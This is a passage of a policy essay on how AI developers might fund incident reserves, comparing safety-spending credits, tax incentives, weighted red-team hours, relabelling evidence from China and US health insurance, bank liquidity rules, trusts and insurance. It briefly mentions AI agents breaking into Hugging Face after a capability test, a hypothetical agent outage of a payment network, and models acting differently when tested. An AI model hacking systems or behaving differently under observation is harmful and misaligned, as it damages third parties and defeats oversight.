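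Neither payment reduced the other. If every dollar of safety investment had reduced the utilities' initial contributions by a dollar, the $7.5 billion would have fallen to $2.5 billion. A credit of 25 cents per dollar would have reduced it to $6.25 billion.

The law did reward safety in two other ways. The formula for dividing contributions took account of each utility's efforts to reduce risk, so a safer company could pay a smaller share. The shares still had to add up to 100 per cent, so the fund lost nothing. AI developers could get the same kind of discount if they paid into a common fund, but not if each held its own reserve. The law also made it easier for a utility with a safety certification to pass the cost of a fire on to customers. The utility no longer had to begin by proving that it had acted reasonably, because regulators would presume that it had unless another party raised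 serious doubt.

According to the Senate committee, the fund was meant as extra insurance for about ten years while the utilities made their equipment safer. It came under strain sooner. In January 2025, fires in Southern California caused damage estimated in the tens of billions of dollars, and investigators suspected that a transmission line had started one of them, the Eaton Fire. Kuang reported in *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund* that claims from that fire were running the fund down. The legislature responded with SB 254, which added $18 billion over ten years, half from shareholders and half from customers. A smaller fund would have run short even sooner. The shortfall doesn't show that the safety investments failed, since nobody can count the fires they prevented.

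SB 254 kept the duties separate. Under Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8386.10*, the large utilities cannot earn an equity return on a further $6 billion of fire prevention approved from 2026. The committee's *SB 254* (2025) names Josh Becker, the senator behind the planned Frontier AI Safety Act, as the bill's author, so he has already worked on a law that requires both kinds of spending.

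The comparison with AI works on the central point, because money already spent on burying a power line can't be used to compensate the owner of a burnt house, just as money already spent on research can't be used to compensate a hacked company. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because California sets utilities' profits and could withhold part of them, but has no such control over AI developers. Its regulators also approve fire prevention plans in advance and can inspect a buried line, whereas it is much harder to check whether a research team made a model safer.

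### What would qualify as safety spending?

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Spending on them has one of the better claims to count towards the reserve, because they rarely help sell a product. But the attack on Hugging Face began with such a test, so a sensible rule would count this spending only if the developer also paid for proper containment.

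Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend. Some of their work has little immediate commercial use, such as studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Other alignment work is central to the product. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models less likely to give harmful advice and also much more pleasant to use. If all of that training counted towards the reserve, so would a large part of ordinary product development.

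Securing model weights protects the public from criminals and hostile governments, but the weights are also among a developer's most valuable property, so any competent company would pay for some protection anyway. A law could set a commercial baseline and count only spending beyond it, such as the cost of defences against a foreign intelligence service.

The case for counting content moderation is weaker. Moderation includes filtering requests and banning abusive customers, and its cost tends to rise with the number of users. A developer that doubled its sales could double its moderation budget, and so earn more credit, without making anyone safer. There is a case for counting filters that block help with weapons, but most of the rest is a normal cost of running an online service.

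Staff time and computing power would be the largest expenses, and both are easy to overstate. A researcher may spend the morning on a safety test and the afternoon making the same model better at writing software. Computing power is the bigger problem because the sums are so large. If Anthropic labelled 5 per cent of its $70.7 billion computing and infrastructure bill for the year to September 2027 as safety work, it would have about $3.5 billion of safety spending, enough to lower the example reserve by almost $900 million. The company pays for much of this capacity whether or not anyone uses it. A safety experiment that ran overnight on idle chips might therefore cost almost nothing extra, even though the company's accounts showed the full average price.

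Work that improves both safety and the product is hard to classify because there is no single correct way to divide a shared cost. If a $100 million training run makes a model more capable and more obedient, an accountant could defend assigning all, half or none of it to safety. Measuring the results may not show how to divide it either. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies that found scores on safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so ordinary progress can look like safety progress.

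In theory, only spending beyond what the developer would have spent for commercial reasons should count, but nobody can observe that amount directly. It would be more practical to publish a short list of activities with little commercial value, count those in full, and exclude work that serves both safety and product development. This would leave out some useful research, but the developer would lose only a discount, whereas counting product development as safety would reduce the money available to victims.

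### Proposals for more safety spending

Some researchers want developers to spend far more on safety than they do now. In October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists, called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a similar recommendation to large technology companies and public funders in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024). Their recommendation also covered work on ethical use.

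If a developer devoted a third of its research spending to safety, the ratio of other research to safety research would be two to one, compared with the tens or hundreds to one that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, excluding the cost of serving customers, was about $6.5 billion. A third of that is $2.2 billion, or more than $4 billion a year before salaries. If every dollar counted in full and credit accumulated, spending at that rate would offset a $10 billion reserve requirement in less than two and a half years.

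The one-third proposals are about spending, so they fit best under a duty separate from the reserve. A fraction is easy to state, but it depends on what counts as safety and as research. A company could meet it by hiring safety researchers, reclassifying existing researchers as safety researchers, or moving other research into its "product" budget.

Tax credits would pay developers to do more safety and security research without requiring it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, proposed a credit of 25 per cent of qualifying research spending. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. The eight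 qualifying areas include alignment and security, but also fairness, data privacy and how people work with AI, so a lot of ordinary product work could qualify.

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the group's proposal with an imaginary developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. He describes the $10 million as tax-exempt income, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the 21 per cent federal corporate rate, whereas a true tax credit would save the whole $10 million. A developer without taxable profits would get nothing from an ordinary credit, so Haykel suggests the government could pay the credit in cash or let the company sell it.

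The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to stop companies from claiming for work they already do. As described, though, it creates a cliff. If Haykel's developer had also spent $40 million the year before, it would get no credit this year, but reclassifying another $100,000 of costs as safety spending would earn it a credit on the full $40.1 million. Crediting only the increase would remove the cliff but make the total benefit much smaller. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists distortions around thresholds among the general risks of badly designed AI taxes.

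The 2026 proposal from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combines a credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety projects. In his separate essay, Arbel compares the research credit with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, he writes, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. A safety research credit could have the same effect on AI developers.

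These tax credits have an advantage over a reserve credit because the government bears the cost. If a tax credit turns out to have paid for ordinary product work, taxpayers have wasted some money, but the reserve is still there for victims.

### Counting hours of testing instead of dollars

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests a way to measure safety work without relying on its cost. The proposal would give three scores to each model that a developer uses inside its own company.

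The first score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do, by multiplying its training compute by factors for its autonomy and reach. Another measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining score, which is the closest to a measure of safety spending, is the number of hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Mehta weights each hour according to the tester's independence and access:

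weighted hours = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

Here hᵢ is the number of hours worked by tester i, ιᵢ is a weight for independence and αᵢ is a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access only through the public interface has a weight of 0.2. Mehta says these weights are placeholders that a pilot would need to adjust.

In Mehta's worked example, a developer's own staff test a model for 1,200 hours with full access. Their independence weight is 0.3, so this counts as 360 hours. Outside contractors work 400 hours with weights of 0.7 for both independence and access, which adds 196. A government institute works 80 hours with full independence but limited access, which adds 32. The 1,680 hours worked therefore count as 588, below the 1,000 required in the example for a model of this risk.

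Under these weights, internal staff would need to work almost 1,400 more hours to close the gap of 412. The government testers could close it in 412 hours with full access, or 1,030 with the access they have now, so developers would have a reason to let outsiders see more. But a company could still reach the whole 1,000 with about 3,300 internal hours, or roughly 21 people working for a month, without giving any outsider access to the model. A rule based on this measure would therefore need a separate minimum for independent testing.

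A model that falls short would face what Mehta calls larger buffers. These are mostly operating restrictions. In his example, the developer has to cut the model off from parts of its network, stop giving it to new users and arrange an independent evaluation. The buffers also include more time and money for safety work, but no fund for victims.

Weighted hours could replace dollars as a measure of testing, because a company can't increase them by paying more rent or charging itself more for computing power. They could also be a condition for partial credit, so that a developer would earn no discount until its models had received enough independent testing. But the hours are a poor measure of other safety work, such as research or protection against theft. They also can't replace money in the reserve, because they can't pay for repairs such as rebuilding a server at Hugging Face.

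Mehta accepts that a model tested for more hours is not always safer, and he would discount testers who keep checking weaknesses that others have already explored. He also warns that his scores could give false assurance, since AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for an auditor to check and no central bank to step in if the buffers fail. These limitations are a reasonable argument for trying out the measure before billions of dollars depend on it.

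### Evidence that companies relabel spending

When a rule rewards one kind of spending, companies have a reason to relabel other costs as that kind. The best evidence comes from a Chinese scheme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25 per cent to 15 per cent for approved high-technology firms. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development. From 2008 the minimum was 3 per cent for firms with sales above 200 million yuan, 6 per cent for those with sales below 50 million and 4 per cent for those in between.

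A hypothetical example shows how tempting this was. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million spends 7.5 million on research, or 2.5 per cent of sales. By relabelling 1.5 million yuan of office costs as research, it reaches 3 per cent. If it meets the other conditions, it then saves 3 million yuan a year in tax without doing any more research.

Zhao Chen and co-authors studied the scheme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (American Economic Review, 2021). Using tax records, they found that unusually large numbers of firms reported research spending just above the thresholds. Chinese firms recorded research as part of their administrative expenses, and other administrative costs dropped abruptly among firms at the threshold, which suggests that firms had relabelled some of those costs as research. Using a model of firms' choices, the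 researchers estimated that this relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

Roughly three-quarters of the reported research was therefore real, and the study found that real research raised productivity. It also concluded that thresholds work better than ordinary tax credits when relabelling is common. This counts somewhat against a credit of 25 cents on every dollar, though perhaps not decisively, because the Chinese scheme covered thousands of firms, while a regulator could closely examine each of the handful of frontier developers.

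American health insurers provide a second example. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer must spend at least 80 per cent of its premiums (85 per cent for large employers' plans), after taxes and fees, on medical claims and improving the quality of care. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to customers, so it gains by describing overheads as quality improvement. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums, $780 million of claims and $10 million of quality improvement would be at 79 per cent and owe $10 million. Reclassifying another $10 million of overheads would bring it to 80 per cent and cancel the refund.

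Federal examiners found that some health insurers had counted part of their rent, executives' salaries, human resources and marketing as spending on improving care, while others counted only the direct cost of quality programmes. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services changed the rule so that only spending "directly related" to improving care would count.

The department had earlier let insurers claim a flat 0.8 per cent of premiums for quality improvement without itemising their spending, until a federal court struck the option down in 2021. A flat allowance removes the temptation to relabel other spending as quality improvement, but it gives the same credit to a company that does no quality work.

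Arbel thinks the danger is smaller for AI because developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But this argument does not apply to relabelling existing work, which requires no diversion or elaborate scheme. A company may only need to read an unclear definition generously, and its staff may sincerely believe that reading.

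Relabelling $100 million of ordinary spending as safety spending would reduce the reserve by $100 million under full counting and by $25 million under the partial credit. Under a separate spending duty, it would not affect the reserve. Such a duty might produce just as much relabelling, or more, since a developer that was $1 billion short of its quota would otherwise have to spend another $1 billion on work that qualifies. But protecting the reserve is a strong reason to prefer separate duties, at least until auditors have some experience of classifying safety work.

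### What an auditor would need to check

An auditor could start by copying Chen's method and examining the whole research budget. If a developer's safety spending rises by $500 million, its other research spending falls by the same amount, and the same people are working on the same models, the developer has probably just relabeled existing work. The auditor would also need to apply this year's definitions to last year's accounts, because a broader definition can make safety spending appear to have grown.

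The health insurance rule suggests a second test of whether each cost relates directly to safety work. Developers should support staff costs with time records and job descriptions, and should not count any of the chief executive's salary. They should support computing costs with logs showing which jobs ran, and base the price on what they paid. Work run on chips that would otherwise be idle should count only at the extra cost of running it. The auditor should also ask whether the company has claimed the same spending under another scheme.

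Financial records cannot show whether the money paid for real safety work, so someone with technical knowledge would have to look at the results. For research, they might read the papers and internal reports. For testing, they would check who did it, what access the testers had, and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

Accounting and technical review are different jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed that California separate them in a similar way, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). It suggested yearly audits of whether companies follow their policies and the law, and separate technical reviews when serious risks arise. Anthropic proposed paying independent evaluators from a state-run fund, so that they would not depend on the companies they check. Their independence matters even more if an auditor's decision could release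 billions of dollars from a reserve. The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license independent verification organisations, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and these organisations might do this work at federal level.

The sums at stake would justify a thorough audit. Suppose a developer claims $4 billion of safety spending: $2.4 billion for computing power, $1 billion for staff and $600 million for overheads. The auditor rejects the overheads, finds that the computing power cost $1.2 billion, and decides that $400 million of the staff costs paid for product improvements. That leaves $1.8 billion, so the reserve falls to $9.55 billion instead of $9 billion. If the developer had already taken out the full $1 billion, it would have to put $550 million back, and it might not have the money by then. A law that offers credit should therefore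 release money only after the audit is complete.

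## Should only readily available funds count?

Even if safety spending earned no credit, a developer could still fill its reserve with assets that would pay very little in an emergency. The strictest rule would count only readily available funds, and would also control who holds them and what they can pay for. Under that rule, an asset counts only if it meets six conditions:

- The developer owned the asset outright when it put it into the reserve.
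- No lender or supplier has a claim on it.
- The holder could sell it within five working days for close to its market price, even in a bad market.
- An independent institution holds it, apart from the developer's other money.
- It is bankruptcy-remote.
- The holder can spend it only on costs that the law lists, such as containing an incident or compensating victims.

Insurance and letters of credit would not count, because they promise money that nobody has yet handed over.

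### What happens to the money in a bankruptcy

A balance in the developer's ordinary bank account can meet the first three conditions but not the other three. The developer could spend it on chips at any time. The money is more likely to be lost through spending than through bankruptcy, because a company in trouble usually spends its cash trying to survive before it files.

When a developer fails, its creditors share whatever is left. Suppose a developer fails with $30 billion in its ordinary accounts, owing $90 billion to suppliers and lenders and $10 billion to victims. If no creditor has priority, and ignoring legal costs, each gets 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims get $3 billion. If $10 billion of the cash had been in a trust for victims, they would have received all $10 billion they were owed, and the suppliers and lenders would have received about 22 cents on the dollar. A trust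 therefore protects victims at the expense of other creditors, who may charge the developer more in return.

A trust changes who owns the money. The developer transfers assets to a trustee, usually a bank, which must use them for the purposes in the trust document. In an American bankruptcy, creditors share the bankrupt company's property, which does not include money that a trustee holds for other people. The developer's creditors could claim only what was left after the trust had met its obligations.

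The trust has to be genuine, though, because if the developer can take money out whenever it likes, a court may decide the money was the developer's all along. Courts can also reverse some transfers a company makes shortly before it fails, so it would be risky to let developers wait until after an incident to fund the trust. Money meant for the developer's own safety staff is more exposed to creditors than money meant for victims, because creditors can often reach assets that a debtor has put in trust for its own benefit. Holding the two funds in separate trusts would stop a dispute over the safety budget from delaying payments to victims.

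A regulator could instead take a security interest, which is a right to be paid first from a particular asset, like a mortgage lender's right over a house. The developer would still own the account but would need the regulator's consent to spend from it. If the developer went bankrupt, the regulator would rank ahead of ordinary creditors for that money but might have to wait for it, because an American bankruptcy filing automatically halts most attempts to collect from the company. The judge can also let the company spend the pledged cash if the regulator gets adequate protection, such as a claim on other assets. A trust is therefore better for money that may be needed within days.

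### How bank regulators grade assets

Bank regulators have already had to decide which assets a firm can rely on in a crisis. The *Liquidity Coverage Ratio*, a standard set by the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors, requires a bank to hold liquid assets worth at least 100 per cent of its net cash outflows over 30 days of severe stress.

The Basel Committee's chapter *High-quality liquid assets* sorts the assets that count into grades. Level 1 includes cash, reserves at the central bank and the safest government securities, which count in full and without limit. Level 2A includes corporate bonds rated AA− or better, and its assets count at 85 per cent of their value. Level 2B includes lower-rated corporate bonds and shares in major stock indices, which count at 50 per cent, and some mortgage securities, which count at 75 per cent. National regulators can exclude Level 2B.

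After the haircuts, Level 2 assets can make up at most 40 per cent of the total, and Level 2B assets at most 15 per cent. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical $10 billion reserve.

| Asset | Market value | Haircut | Value after haircut | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills (Level 1) | $5 billion | 0% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| AA-rated corporate bonds (Level 2A) | $1 billion | 15% | $0.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
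| Shares in large listed companies (Level 2B) | $4 billion | 50% | $2 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | | $7.85 billion | $6.88 billion |

Level 2B assets can contribute at most 15/85 of the other two grades combined, which here is 15/85 × $5.85 billion = $1.03 billion. The $4 billion of shares therefore count for about a quarter of their market value. Level 2 assets make up 27 per cent of the total, so the 40 per cent cap has no effect.

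Two of the operating rules would suit an AI reserve. Banks must regularly sell or borrow against a representative part of their liquid assets to prove that they can turn them into cash. If an asset stops qualifying, perhaps because of a rating downgrade, the bank can keep counting it for 30 days while it finds a replacement.

The Basel approach would need changing in other ways. A bank's liquid assets are there to keep the bank from failing, so they remain its property and aren't reserved for any particular group of victims if it does fail. The Basel Committee excludes assets with any legal restriction on their sale, which would rule out assets in a trust. A law for AI developers would have to exclude assets subject to any claims other than those the reserve exists to pay. Banks also can't count money they have set aside for rent and salaries, whereas an AI reserve might need to pay safety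 researchers during a pause. A solvent bank with suitable collateral can usually borrow from its central bank if its liquid assets run low. AI developers have no such lender, which is a reason for stricter rules on their reserves.

### Money paid in before a default

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a financial trade, so that if one of them defaults, the other still gets paid. It can collect money from its members in advance or ask them for it after a default. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a standard from international committees of central banks and securities regulators, requires a clearing house to cover its exposure to each member with "margin and other prefunded financial resources". This means money or collateral it already has, so money it would have to ask for after a default doesn't count. The deposit it takes from each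 member, called initial margin, should cover its exposure to that member in at least 99 per cent of the outcomes it predicts.

CPSS-IOSCO's wording is looser for extreme conditions. It asks for "additional financial resources" but does not repeat the word "prefunded". The riskiest and most important clearing houses need enough to withstand the default of the two members that would cost them most, and the others need enough to withstand the costliest single default. If the two members would leave losses of $3 billion and $2 billion after their deposits ran out, the clearing house would need another $5 billion.

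An AI reserve could have layers like a clearing house's, with cash for losses that a regulator can reasonably foresee and perhaps promises to pay for larger ones. But the regulator could not set the boundary between the layers the way a clearing house does. Clearing houses measure their exposures every day from market prices, whereas nobody can calculate a loss that 99 per cent of AI accidents would stay below.

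Clearing houses, payment systems and similar institutions must also hold liquid assets worth at least six months of their operating expenses, so that they can recover from business losses or close in an orderly way. This is the nearest equivalent to a reserve that would pay for safety work during a pause. The assets must be "of high quality and sufficiently liquid", and CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2025) examined how 34 institutions in 27 jurisdictions interpreted this requirement. Some held no cash, and others counted corporate bonds or municipal bond funds. Only a few regularly checked whether their assets were still liquid enough, and a few did not keep this money separate from what they needed for members' defaults and other risks.

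These were regulated institutions at the centre of the financial system, and AI developers would probably stretch a vague definition at least as far. A reserve law should therefore name the eligible assets and prevent developers from counting the same dollar towards two requirements. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024) lets a firm either hold liquid assets or demonstrate "legally certain access" to them. A reserve law should avoid similar wording because it could cover many kinds of promise.

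### Which of a developer's assets would pass?

Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government for up to a year, easily qualify as readily available. The market for them is enormous, and investors tend to buy them in a crisis. Longer government bonds are riskier because their prices fall further when interest rates rise. A one-percentage-point rise in rates takes about 0.5 per cent off the price of a six-month bill but about 8 per cent off a ten-year bond. The strict rule should probably exclude government bonds with more than a year or so to run.

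Large bank deposits are not fully safe, because federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A $10 billion deposit is almost entirely an unsecured loan to the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its customers, many of them technology start-ups, could not withdraw their uninsured deposits until the government guaranteed them over the weekend. The Basel Committee does not include deposits at commercial banks in its list of liquid assets. A bank that has also lent to the developer may be able to keep the deposit to cover the loan. A reserve still needs some cash for the first hours of an incident, but that cash should be spread over several banks that have given up the right to keep it to cover a loan.

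A developer's own shares should not count towards the reserve. On Anthropic's first day of trading, 0.5 per cent of the company was worth about $10 billion. If the share price fell by 60 per cent after a catastrophe, that stake would be worth $4 billion, and selling it quickly would push the price down further. The developer can also issue new shares after an incident, so putting shares in a reserve beforehand adds very little.

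Shares in AI partners, such as chipmakers and cloud companies, are harder to judge. Some of these companies are in major stock indices, and the Basel rules would let a bank count their shares at half their market value if the price had not fallen by more than 40 per cent in a month during past market stress. But past crises are a poor guide to how these shares would behave after an AI catastrophe. If governments responded by halting training across the industry, demand for chips and data centres could collapse just as victims made their claims. Shares worth $2 billion would count as $1 billion under the Basel rules, but would raise only $600 million after a 70 per cent fall.

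The Basel Committee deals with the same wrong-way risk in banking by excluding shares and bonds issued by banks and other financial institutions, since a banking crisis would hit them too. By the same reasoning, an AI reserve should exclude the securities of AI developers and their main suppliers. Broad stock market funds are only a partial solution, because those companies now make up a large part of the market.

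Prepaid compute fits better under a separate duty to spend on safety, though it is the most tempting asset to count towards the reserve because developers buy so much of it and safety work depends on it. Investigators could use it to rerun a model that had misbehaved, and safety researchers could use it for tests during a pause. But developers can't pay salaries or hospital bills with it. Their contracts may forbid them to resell it, and if many developers paused at once, there would be few buyers. Some victims might accept compute, as Hugging Face's request to OpenAI suggests, but most would need money.

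Under the strict rule, a reserve would consist of Treasury bills and some cash. Other assets could still help a developer in an emergency, but they would not count towards the reserve.

### The cost of idle money

The case against the strict rule is that idle money is expensive. A developer's investors expect a much higher return than Treasury bills pay, so every dollar in the reserve earns less than it costs the company to raise. The annual cost is

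R × (k − y)

where R is the size of the reserve, k is the developer's cost of capital (the yearly return its investors require) and y is the yield on the reserve's assets. For a $10 billion reserve, a 12 per cent cost of capital and a 4 per cent yield, the cost is $10 billion × 8 per cent, or $0.8 billion a year. Over ten years that comes to $8 billion, even if no incident ever happens. The developer could have spent that money on safety.

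Banks face the same problem. The Bank of England's *The prudential liquidity framework* (2022) warns that requiring banks to hold liquid assets against every deposit would be very costly and would leave them less to lend. The Bank of England does not expect banks to insure themselves against every conceivable shock, partly because it can lend to them.

The rule would be harder on smaller developers, which could protect the largest ones from competition. Suppose a company with $500 million of revenue has to hold $200 million, and its investors require a 20 per cent return because a young company is riskier. The reserve would cost it $32 million a year, or 6.4 per cent of its revenue. By contrast, $0.8 billion is about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The smaller company would also pay proportionally more for lawyers, trustees and auditors, and might struggle to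 raise the $200 million.

For those large developers, though, the formula probably overstates the cost. Anthropic already has far more than $10 billion in cash and short-term investments, which usually earn close to the yield on Treasury bills, so moving $10 billion of them into a trust would cost the company very little in lost income. It would also lose the freedom to spend the money, which might matter a great deal in a few years but is unlikely to matter much now.

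Finance theory suggests another reason to doubt the 12 per cent figure. Investors require 12 per cent because the business is risky, but Treasury bills carry almost no risk. Suppose a developer has a business worth $90 billion and puts $10 billion of new money into bills yielding 4 per cent. A tenth of the company is now almost riskless, so investors should accept 11.2 per cent on the whole (90 per cent of 12 plus 10 per cent of 4). On this view, the reserve costs shareholders almost nothing beyond taxes, the fees for raising money, and any good projects that the developer has to give up. Those costs are small for a company that can raise money easily, but they are large for a small developer that has trouble raising it.

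A legislature could help smaller developers by phasing in the reserve over several years or by basing its size on the risks of their models. It should be wary of a discount based on revenue alone, because a small company's agents could also break into Hugging Face. The cost of keeping money idle is a good reason to consider letting small developers count some outsiders' promises of funding towards the reserve.

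### A reserve that nobody can use

A badly written reserve rule can make the money unusable. The economist Charles Goodhart has told a parable about a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and is relieved to find one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires at least one taxi to be at the station at all times. A law that required developers to hold $10 billion at all times would work the same way, since any developer that spent part of the reserve on an incident would break the law.

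Bank regulators tried to avoid this problem. The Basel Committee calls it "entirely appropriate" for banks to use their liquid assets in a crisis and let their ratio fall below 100 per cent. A bank that does this must notify its supervisor immediately and explain why the ratio fell, how it is responding and how long it expects the shortfall to last. The supervisor's response should depend on the cause, size, duration and frequency of the shortfall.

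Banks still seem reluctant to use their liquid assets. *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reports a 2019 survey in which 13 of 23 authorities had seen evidence that banks would hesitate to draw on them under stress. Eighteen thought banks might fear the market's reaction, and 13 cited fear of the supervisor's response. Between 2016 and 2022, no large British bank in the study let its liquidity ratio fall below 100 per cent, even in the first two years, when the legal minimum was lower.

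That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because British banks had not faced a severe and lasting outflow of cash since the rule began. A 2019 exercise is more informative, because the Bank of England asked banks how they would respond to such an outflow. They would have used their liquid assets at the start, but almost all planned to get back to 100 per cent by the end, in some cases by cutting their lending. Banks have been similarly cautious with their capital buffers, the extra shareholders' money they keep to absorb losses. Victoria Saporta said in a Bank of England speech, *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, that fear of breaching regulatory thresholds for capital had played a crucial role in how banks behaved during the pandemic.

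AI developers might be less reluctant than banks to draw on their reserves, since they have no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight. But lenders and large customers could still see drawing on the reserve as a sign of serious trouble. A developer's reluctance would do little harm while it had plenty of other cash, because it could pay for an incident from its ordinary accounts. If cash were short, though, it might cut its monitoring team to avoid touching the reserve.

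### Withdrawing and refilling

Taking some decisions about the reserve away from the developer would make its reluctance to use the reserve less of a problem. It would also stop a failing developer from spending the reserve on ordinary bills. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Cost | Who authorises the payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and investigation | The developer, up to 5 per cent of the reserve; the regulator above that | The developer notifies the regulator within 24 hours and an auditor checks the spending afterwards |
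| Repair for affected third parties | The trustee | The victim shows evidence of its loss, without having to win a lawsuit |
| Safety work during a pause | The regulator, which can also order a withdrawal | Monthly payments for named staff and tests, up to a fixed share of the reserve |
| Damages and settlements | The trustee | A final judgment, or a settlement that the regulator has approved |

With a $10 billion reserve, the developer could draw $500 million immediately, even if an incident began on a Saturday night. If the auditor found that the developer had spent some of this on ordinary business, the developer would have to return that money with interest. The regulator would need to approve settlements, because a developer could otherwise settle generously with a favoured business partner and leave less for other claimants. The list of permitted uses should exclude the developer's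 defence lawyers. It should also exclude civil penalties, because paying them from the reserve would move money from victims to the state.

The law also needs to set a deadline for refilling the reserve. A short deadline would make the developer reluctant to use the reserve and could force it to raise money at a bad time. Anthropic's operating cash flow averaged $2.2 billion a quarter over the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, replacing $4 billion within three months would take almost two quarters of cash flow, while replacing it over a year would take a little under half of that year's cash flow. With no deadline, the reserve might stay empty through a second incident.

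The Bank of England gives banks a "reasonable period", rather than a fixed deadline, to rebuild their reserves. The period depends on how much a bank has used and how long the stress is likely to last. That flexibility relies on supervisors who already know each bank well, and an AI regulator would start without that knowledge. A default of 12 months, which the regulator could extend if the developer published a credible plan, seems safer. The plan should name the source of the money. In the 2025 review by CPMI-IOSCO, most institutions with plans to raise new equity relied mainly on voluntary contributions from shareholders, who might well refuse after a disaster.

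A warning level above the minimum would let the regulator act before the reserve ran low. The Bank of Jamaica's *The Liquidity Coverage Ratio* (2026) sets one at 120 per cent for liquid assets in the local currency. Banks that fall below the 100 per cent minimum must produce a plan to restore their ratio and suspend discretionary payouts, such as dividends. For a $10 billion AI reserve, the warning level would be $12 billion. Suspending dividends and share buybacks until the reserve was full again would make sense for AI developers too, since it would keep cash in the company without punishing it for paying victims. It would put little pressure on a young developer that pays no dividends, so the regulator might also need the power to delay its next large training run.

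## Should promises from banks, insurers and investors count?

The strict rule excludes every promise, even one from a strong bank or insurer, and this is expensive for developers. If a bank charged 1.5 per cent a year to promise $500 million, the developer would pay $7.5 million a year. Keeping that amount in Treasury bills would cost it $40 million a year, using the earlier 8-point gap between cost of capital and yield. The saving is worthwhile only if the bank would pay when an incident happened.

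Suppose a developer's AI agents shut down a payment network for two days, and shops claim $2 billion in lost sales. The developer denies responsibility and blames a flaw in the network's software. Its reserve includes a promise from a bank, insurer or investor to pay up to $500 million. The kind of promise determines whether that money arrives in a week, in five years or never.

### Five kinds of promise

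A letter of credit would probably pay out first, because the bank looks only at documents. If the letter lets the regulator claim the money by presenting a signed statement that an incident has occurred, the bank must pay even if the developer denies doing anything wrong. The bank normally has about a week to check the documents. It can refuse if they don't match the letter's terms, if the letter has expired or, rarely, if there is serious fraud. The developer's bankruptcy doesn't usually prevent payment, because the money comes from the bank.

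The developer must then repay the bank. A letter of credit is therefore closer to a loan agreed in advance than to insurance, and a bank that doubts it will be repaid will ask for collateral. If the bank asks for $500 million in cash, the developer ties up as much money as it would have put in a trust, and pays the bank's fee as well. This is most likely to happen to small developers, which have the most to gain from avoiding idle cash.

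A surety also expects the developer to repay it, and it can often demand collateral after signing if the developer's finances weaken. It tends to pay more slowly than a bank because it pays only when the developer has failed to meet an obligation, and it will want to investigate whether that has happened. In the payment network case, it could adopt the developer's defence and wait for a court to decide. A bond that obliged the surety to pay whenever the regulator declared a default would work much more like a letter of credit.

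With liability insurance, the developer pays a premium and any deductible, and the insurer bears the rest of the loss itself. But an insurer has many more grounds for refusing a claim. The insurance lawyer David Halbreich describes several of them in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Policies for professional mistakes usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and some exclude conduct before a "retroactive date". If a developer trained a model in 2026 and the shops sued in 2028, the developer would need a 2028 policy that covered conduct in 2026. After a merger, a claim about conduct both before and after the deal can be covered by neither the old policy nor the new one. Insurers also ask developers about testing and human oversight, and if a wrong answer becomes part of the policy, the insurer may use it to deny the claim.

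In the payment network case, the insurer would probably pay the developer's lawyers long before it paid any shop. Some policies deduct those legal fees from the limit, so a $60 million defence would leave $440 million of a $500 million limit for victims.

In a catastrophe bond, investors put up the whole sum in advance. A separate company holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly return. If an event defined in the contract occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. About 60 per cent of deals last three years, according to a Swiss Re executive in Patria.cz's *Z okraje do mainstreamu* (2026).

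The main danger with a catastrophe bond is that an event will do great damage without meeting the bond's conditions for paying out. Jamaica had a $150 million bond whose payout depended on a hurricane's central air pressure. Hurricane Beryl battered the island in July 2024 without meeting that condition, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa met it in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full $150 million.

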